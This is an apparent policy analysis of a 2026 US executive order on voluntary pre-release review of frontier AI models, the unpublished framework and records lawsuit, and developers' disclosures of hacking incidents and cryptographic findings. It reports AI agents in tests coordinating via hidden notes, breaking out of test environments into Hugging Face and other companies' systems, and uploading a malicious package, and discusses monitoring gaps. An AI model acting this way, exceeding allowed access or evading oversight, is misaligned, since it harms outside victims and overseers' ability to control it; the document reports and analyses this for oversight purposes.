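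The same applies to outsiders who find flaws. An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Amazon lost a product it was selling to its cloud customers. The next partner to find a bypass may report it only to the developer, and the government would then have to rely on the developer's opinion of how serious it is.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew that if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

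## The US framework for reviewing models before release

The voluntary process that Kessler referred to comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The process lets developers give the government early access to their strongest models. Officials finished the detailed rules by the start of August but have refused to publish them. Outsiders have to infer how the process works from the order, leaks, the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the government's descriptions of the documents it is withholding.

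### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order doesn't define the threshold by a test score or, as President Biden's order did, by an amount of computing power, so a developer can't tell from public information whether its next model will be covered.

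Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to fail them and so avoid review. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, since companies need to know it to plan their launches. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the agencies decide when that is.

Under the framework, developers can:

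- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before the later public release. Just Security points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long the partners' early access lasts. If a developer planned to release a model publicly on 1 March 2027, after two weeks with partners, the partners would get it on 15 February and the government could have it from 16 January, 44 days before the public. The order limits only the government's stage, so if the partners had the model for two months, the whole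 process would take about three.

The order also gives developers some protection by subjecting the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. These correspond closely to the reasons companies give for withholding information. However, under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency would need to rely on a separate contract or another law to get compensation.

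Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

### The draft abandoned in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Politico obtained the draft, which had the same title, classified test and clause against licensing, according to PPC Land (2026). The clearest difference is that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30.

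*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An unnamed official said David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. PPC Land also lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents, and OpenAI among the supporters.

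Some critics feared that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own testing. The shorter window did not remove that problem, as Britain found in September when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test first.

The change probably helped the reviewers as well as the companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had counted as covered and each review had taken the full time, the average number under review at once would have been:

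90-day reviews: (6 ÷ 90) × 90 = 6 models

30-day reviews: (6 ÷ 90) × 30 = 2 models

Thirty days is also generous compared with the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but specialists who found something unexpected in the third week might still run out of time.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft's drawbacks were worth accepting. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. This is roughly what happened on 12 June, after Trump had signed the order but before the agencies had written the framework.

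### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three unnamed sources then told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

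Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended those meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) also attributes the lack of definitions to a person familiar with the briefing, who may be one of Axios's sources.

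The missing definitions matter because "state-of-the-art" is relative. If it means only the single best model, the second-place developer can skip the review, even if its model is more dangerous than anything on sale six months earlier, whereas a definition that includes any model close to the best could leave the government with a dozen to examine. It is also unclear how this wording fits with the order, which bases coverage on a model's score in a classified cyber test.

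Axios's sources said that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which no other American rule does. But the order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has a model, so the sentence may be about government employees. The published accounts don't settle this, though I find the second reading more likely because a developer that could not use its own model would struggle to fix whatever the reviewers found.

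Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release and said that people from several agencies would review them. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the national cyber director and the Treasury and commerce secretaries were leading the work together, and the White House had not put any one official in charge. A developer that disputed a finding might have to persuade all three.

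### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework. It sued the agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) requests the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the participants' names, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It also seeks records about GOLD EAGLE, which the government set up under another section of the order as a clearinghouse for software flaws.

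The group wanted a quick answer because each new model might go through the review before outsiders could examine the rules. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October the government sent Protect Democracy an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

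| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged discussions |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged discussions |
| 28 notices to developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

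The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the notices. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which companies ordinarily keep from their rivals. A list of partners would also show a foreign intelligence service where to look for a powerful model outside the developer's defences. Still, the agencies could probably black out the names and release the dates and the models.

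The government would find it harder to justify withholding the framework itself. The White House official told Axios in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Yet the national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later, which American rules have allowed under stricter conditions. The exemption for privileged discussions mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision. Courts are less willing to let an agency hide a policy that it has adopted and applies, and a group of companies has already seen this one.

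The second record, which the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, is a draft of the order written three days after Trump declined to sign the earlier version. A government does not need a statute to invite companies to share their models, which may explain the lack of a fuller legal memo, but it would need legal authority to stop a company from releasing a model. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

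### How the review of GPT-5.6 worked

GPT-5.6 went through the process before the framework existed, but its launch is the best-documented example. OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, including at White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 25 June one unnamed source said the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

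OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June, when it opened a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported that there were around 20. OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and developers. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which a source had confirmed the day before. OpenAI also said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July.

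The sequence matches the order quite closely. The government had access for about a month, followed by trusted partners and then everyone else. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch on 26 June, so the government's request delayed it by 13 days. That delay matters in a market where rivals release models every few weeks, but it is far less than opponents of the May draft had feared.

At first it was unclear whether the government chose the customers. OpenAI's post said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. The October index supports this account, because it describes notices to developers about partners "cleared" for access, the earliest dated the day before the preview opened.

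Outsiders know very little about what the review found. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published a list of those changes or a test result that prompted one. The officials may have found serious flaws or just needed two weeks to become comfortable with a model that OpenAI had already secured.

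#### Reviews since July

The 28 notices are the main public evidence of what has happened since. They cover 84 days, so the government sent one every three days on average. That suggests regular work, but it doesn't show how many models were involved, because a single model could account for many notices if its developer kept adding partners. Some notices may also concern Mythos 5, because the Commerce Department let certain partners use it from 26 June, before the framework existed.

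The latest notice is dated 17 September, two days after the parties told the court which documents the government would look for. The list probably ends there because the search didn't cover later documents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, but the government hasn't published how long it had either model or what it concluded. The White House's September request on British testing is better evidence that reviews continued, since it reportedly covered every new frontier model.

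### Whether the process is voluntary

The administration bases its position on the order's text and narrow scope. In a social media post on the day Trump signed the order, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the order.

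Officials have said little publicly about why they want so much flexibility, but there are reasonable arguments for it. A government can change an informal framework in a week if a new model makes the old tests useless. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security spent months on its compulsory reporting rule under President Biden and never finished it. Engineers may also speak more freely when their answers are not part of a formal application.

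Critics on the left and right reply that the process already works like a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the government now sets the standards, picks the early customers and decides when the public gets a model. According to the Center, the export controls on Anthropic made the framework compulsory in practice, because every developer saw what could happen to a company that displeased the administration. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it objects that nothing prevents abuse. Its hypothetical example is officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out the Democrats.

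The Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The paper calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. That was a fair description in June. The framework may since have given developers clearer instructions, but the reported lack of definitions suggests that much of the problem remains.

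Critics who call the framework a licensing system are mostly right about the largest developers. Licensing usually means that a company must get permission to do something and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. OpenAI waited for approval, and Kessler made clear in his July testimony that companies outside the process risked restrictions on their models. An ordinary licensing law would also include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. As far as outsiders can verify, the framework gives developers none of these protections.

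No developer is publicly known to have refused a review, however, which leaves a gap in the evidence. OpenAI supported even the 90-day draft, so it might have cooperated without a threat. A company with a less capable model could perhaps decline without further pressure from the government. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that once officials see a national security risk, the company has no room to refuse.

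Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but feared that the NSA director's discretion could let the government punish companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Publishing the criteria would make such punishment easier to detect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its evaluation criteria before the August meeting.

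### Smaller companies and open models

Companies outside the August meeting complain that their largest rivals have read the rules and they have not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

A start-up whose next model might qualify cannot plan for a review it knows only from press reports. Early access could also give trusted partners an advantage over competitors. If a bank and a small security firm both sell fraud detection, but only the bank is a trusted partner, the bank could spend weeks repairing its software and improving its product with a model that the security firm can't buy. Protect Democracy complains that independent software developers have no visible way to become partners.

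Developers of open models are divided over their exclusion, which spares them a month's delay and some paperwork. But Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could choose to submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

Leaving open models out of the framework is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model but can't take back released weights, so a review before release is worth more for an open model. The administration may have concluded that Chinese developers would never submit their open models and that a rule for American companies alone would only hold those companies back. The administration can also test an open model after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can use the model too.

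### What a cyber test leaves out

The order's classified test measures only hacking ability, so it would not flag a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone produce a pathogen. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", might be broad enough to include such a model, but the order gives the NSA no biological test to apply. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the NSA leads the new process, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

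Even within cybersecurity, a capability test reveals little about what a model does without being asked. Suppose two models each solve 70 of 100 hacking tasks. One always stays inside the test environment, while the other breaks into an outside server during five tasks because that is quicker. They get the same score, although an agency could safely use only the first. Reviewers would notice the difference only if they also read the logs of what each model did.

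The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protection against outside threats. But a model's own behaviour can become an outside threat. Nolan writes that OpenAI's security researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents in an internal test began leaving notes for one another. This was weeks before GPT-5.6 reached its first partners, while officials were still arguing about the draft order.

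The timing of the reviews creates another gap. If companies submit models that are almost ready for sale, their staff may already have used them for months. A review that starts 30 days before the partners get a model cannot prevent an accident during those months, and the order does not require developers to report one. Reviewers might never see a model that the company does not plan to release.

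The framework also seems to give the government little information about developers' security. Its reported rules on storage and logs protect a model during the review, not the copies on the developer's own servers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum that told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and technical help. Officials may therefore learn more about a developer's defences from this work than from the review, if companies agree to take part.

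Outside evaluators could focus on the dangers the government does not test for, but they would need to know which ones those are. Protect Democracy makes this point about the Hugging Face attack. Researchers now designing tests for models that escape and coordinate with each other can't find out whether the federal review already includes such a test.

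## What developers told governments about the hacking incidents and cryptographic findings of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and by the end of September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet. Hugging Face had detected the July attack itself, so the authorities would have heard about it even if OpenAI had said nothing. For the cryptographic findings, they probably had no source other than the developers.

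### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI explained in a technical report that it had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from that report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes Hugging Face's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | AI agents in OpenAI's tests communicate with each other in unexpected ways |
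| Early July | Agents compromise an internal OpenAI system and cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects what its models did |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The company whose models carried out the attack learned of it after the victim, law enforcement and the public did. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose it was. In the days before the company found out, investigators could have been looking for a criminal gang or a foreign state.

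OpenAI noticed the intrusion six days after it ended, then acted quickly. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It also concluded that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but it apparently wasn't using them on the tests involved.

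Legal deadlines for reporting incidents do little about slow detection, because they generally start when the company learns of the incident. A developer that monitors its tests carelessly therefore gets more time to report. If the five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice applied, OpenAI had until 24 July, and it had disclosed the incident publicly by 21 July. A duty to monitor internal tests would probably have helped Hugging Face more than a shorter deadline.

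It is unclear when OpenAI first told any government about the attack. The company reported it to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required this. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

#### How OpenAI described it

In its first account, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. That was a good reason to publish early, but the company's description of the attack also made its models sound impressive.

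OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but then concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A cyber agency needs to know about a breach, but a ministry that plans to run AI agents on its own network needs to know that the agents may break rules to finish a job. If OpenAI had sent only its first account, and only to cyber agencies, that ministry might not have learned of this risk.

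OpenAI also disclosed that a "highly capable, internal-only research model" had been responsible for most of the attack, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. Developers seldom describe such models, and outsiders learned about this one because it had attacked another company. The US pre-release review might never have covered it.

Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with its own records. OpenAI (2026) also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of the attack, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Outside reviewers make the account more credible, although OpenAI chose them.

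### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

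Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. Deception by the model could have made an incident reportable in California, so whether a developer owes the state a report depends largely on its own reading of its logs. A developer that doesn't examine them closely could honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

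It is unclear when Anthropic, Meta and Google each noticed their incidents, or how soon they told the affected companies and any government. Without those dates, nobody can judge whether they reported promptly. No law in California, New York or the EU clearly required them to report these incidents.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes the other companies' disclosures as following OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement may have led them to search their old logs and find intrusions that nobody had noticed. Or some of them may have already known and come forward only when silence had become riskier. A reporting law would help only in the second case, because companies can't report intrusions they haven't found.

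On 22 July, a government could have asked every frontier developer whether its models had ever entered an outsider's system, when that happened, and when staff first knew. The EU's AI Office sent developers questions about security and monitoring a month later. UK AISI didn't need to wait for a developer's account when models misbehaved in one of its own tests, because its staff had the logs.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

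The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can compel companies to provide information. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it began that summer. The FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

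Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. The agency did not need a new AI law to do this because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Subpoenas could fill many of the gaps in the companies' accounts. Internal messages might show who at OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour in May, whether anyone asked to stop the tests, and what managers decided. They might also include the missing dates for Anthropic's four incidents. Executives testifying under oath have a strong reason to be accurate, and investigators can compare their answers with the documents.

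The FTC confirmed its subpoenas about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and an investigation of this size can take years. It can establish what went wrong, but it can't warn other potential victims within days of an attack. Its legal question, whether a company misled its customers about safety, is also narrower than a national security agency's and has little to do with whether a foreign state could steal the model that attacked Hugging Face. The FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential. It can share the information with other law enforcement agencies, but the NSA and CAISI are not law enforcement agencies.

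State investigators may add to the pressure. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) includes a machine-written summary that mentions an official investigation by Alabama, but the summary is weak evidence until the state's own documents confirm the investigation.

Investigations after an incident give companies another reason to say less, because an admission like OpenAI's that it could have reacted sooner is as useful to a lawyer suing the company as to other developers. The FTC could reduce this risk by treating prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for leniency, while punishing companies that leave out something important.

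### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Websites, banks and governments use cryptography to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. Widely used methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on mathematical problems that, as far as is known, nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Because a large quantum computer could solve them, NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that are based on different problems.

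On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that they had promptly told the US government, that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

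Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Keeping the methods secret is easy to justify, but without the dates, outsiders cannot check the claim that the companies reported promptly.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the developers had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This sounds more alarming than the joint statement, but an attack that needs a huge amount of computing power is compatible with "no immediate threat".

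No victim forced either company to disclose its cryptographic findings, whereas OpenAI would eventually have had to disclose the July incident because it had a victim. A mathematical discovery leaves no trace on anyone else's servers, so if both companies had kept quiet, the government would have learned of the weaknesses only through a leak, an employee interview, or its own codebreakers. None of the incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the EU clearly covers a discovery that has not yet harmed anyone.

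The companies had reasons to speak up, since their own systems use the same cryptography and Anthropic had learned in June what could happen to a developer that lost officials' confidence. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote that the companies had committed in a "White House Accord" to act responsibly.

The NSA, the main recipient, also had mixed motives. As a codebreaking agency, it could have gained from keeping the weaknesses secret, but VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. That counts in its favour, although outsiders can't know whether it is also using the findings against targets that haven't upgraded yet.

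#### What an early warning is worth

On 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that frontier companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later.

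That last point is why a warning can be urgent even if no attack works yet. Suppose a foreign ministry needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and takes three years to replace its encryption. It sends its last vulnerable message in year 3, and the message must stay secret until year 13. If an enemy can read the old encryption from year 8, that message is exposed for:

(3 + 10) − 8 = 5 years

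If the ministry had started a year earlier, it would have sent its last vulnerable message in year 2, and a year's worth of messages would have been safe. Months of private talks therefore leave more messages vulnerable, even if nobody can use the weaknesses today. The companies and the NSA presumably thought they needed the time to understand the findings and prepare the guidance.

Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain is keeping its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may be moving faster because they are attractive targets and have plenty of engineers. But they also know what the weaknesses are, so a bank deciding how fast to move would be sensible to consider their schedule.

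#### A confusing public warning

The NSA issued a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director on the same day as its advisory. The agencies wrote that recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Neither the statement nor the advisory identified the discoveries, and many people looked for an explanation in Anthropic's other news that week.

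On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic did not think the attack was practical, but it had become slightly less confident in the standards' long-term security. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), published by the trade publication CyberScoop, linked the NSA's advisory to this research, but Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the connection was unclear.

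The published research and the secret findings were unrelated. The research raised a small doubt about the new standards, while the secret findings were about the old ones. Confusing the two could have done harm, because a reader might reasonably have waited for something better than post-quantum cryptography when the NSA wanted the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up the confusion in their joint statement three days after the advisory.

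Hints about the affected algorithms were circulating. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been among those briefed and advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". The NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive systems to remove several common cryptographic methods, but it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet upgrade. These hints don't prove which algorithms are weak, but foreign intelligence services can read them too, so the secrecy probably did more to protect the methods of attack than to hide which algorithms were affected.

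Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday, a US official had told Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The request reportedly came weeks before the public warning. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people.

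On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement does not rule out a request to pause one kind of research, which would not necessarily slow AI in general. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities as good practice, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were strengthening safeguards against misuse.

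Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work. This fear is reasonable because frontier developers largely secure and police themselves, and the NSA may have had no way to check their defences thoroughly. A pause limits how much there is to steal. If the agency had had good information about the companies' security, it might have settled for asking them to fix particular weaknesses.

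Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing research in an essay for Fortune on 4 December. She supported careful disclosure but wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research, she argued, would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and defenders would learn about them later. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. It suited both companies, which wanted to continue their research.

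The events partly support her. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third probably could too. But both had some of the world's strongest models, and a rival six months behind might need six months to catch up. A pause of a few weeks, while the companies secured their findings and the NSA prepared its guidance, seems defensible to me, but in a year defenders would probably lose most of their head start.

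### Britain and the independent experts

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA".

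Whitehouse's confirmation is the best public evidence from outside the United States that the weaknesses are real. He did not name the affected algorithms, and it is unclear whether British specialists had reproduced the result or only reviewed American material. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment. Britain had to wait to be told about the findings, even though it has its own codebreakers and one of the closest intelligence relationships with the United States. The companies' statement mentioned reporting the findings only to the US government. A country without such close ties would have to decide how quickly to replace its encryption based on a press release.

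Independent cryptographers had even less information, although Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

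A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains how outsiders can check these cryptographic findings. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result, a subtler speed-up, is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

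The public has neither code nor a proof for the December findings. The companies could have let a few outside cryptographers examine the work in confidence and announce only whether it was correct. Anthropic had already done something similar with its lattice research, showing it to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. It is unclear whether that group, or anyone else independent of the companies and the governments, has seen the secret findings.

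## Outside reviewers working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 increased demands for independent checks on AI developers. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). He wanted other developers to do the same. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its programme as a way to keep that pledge.

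### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six reviewers have Anthropic laptops, office space at the company and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. This access presumably includes many internal messages and logs. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the reviewers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

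METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It lists UK AISI among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably survive a falling-out with Anthropic.

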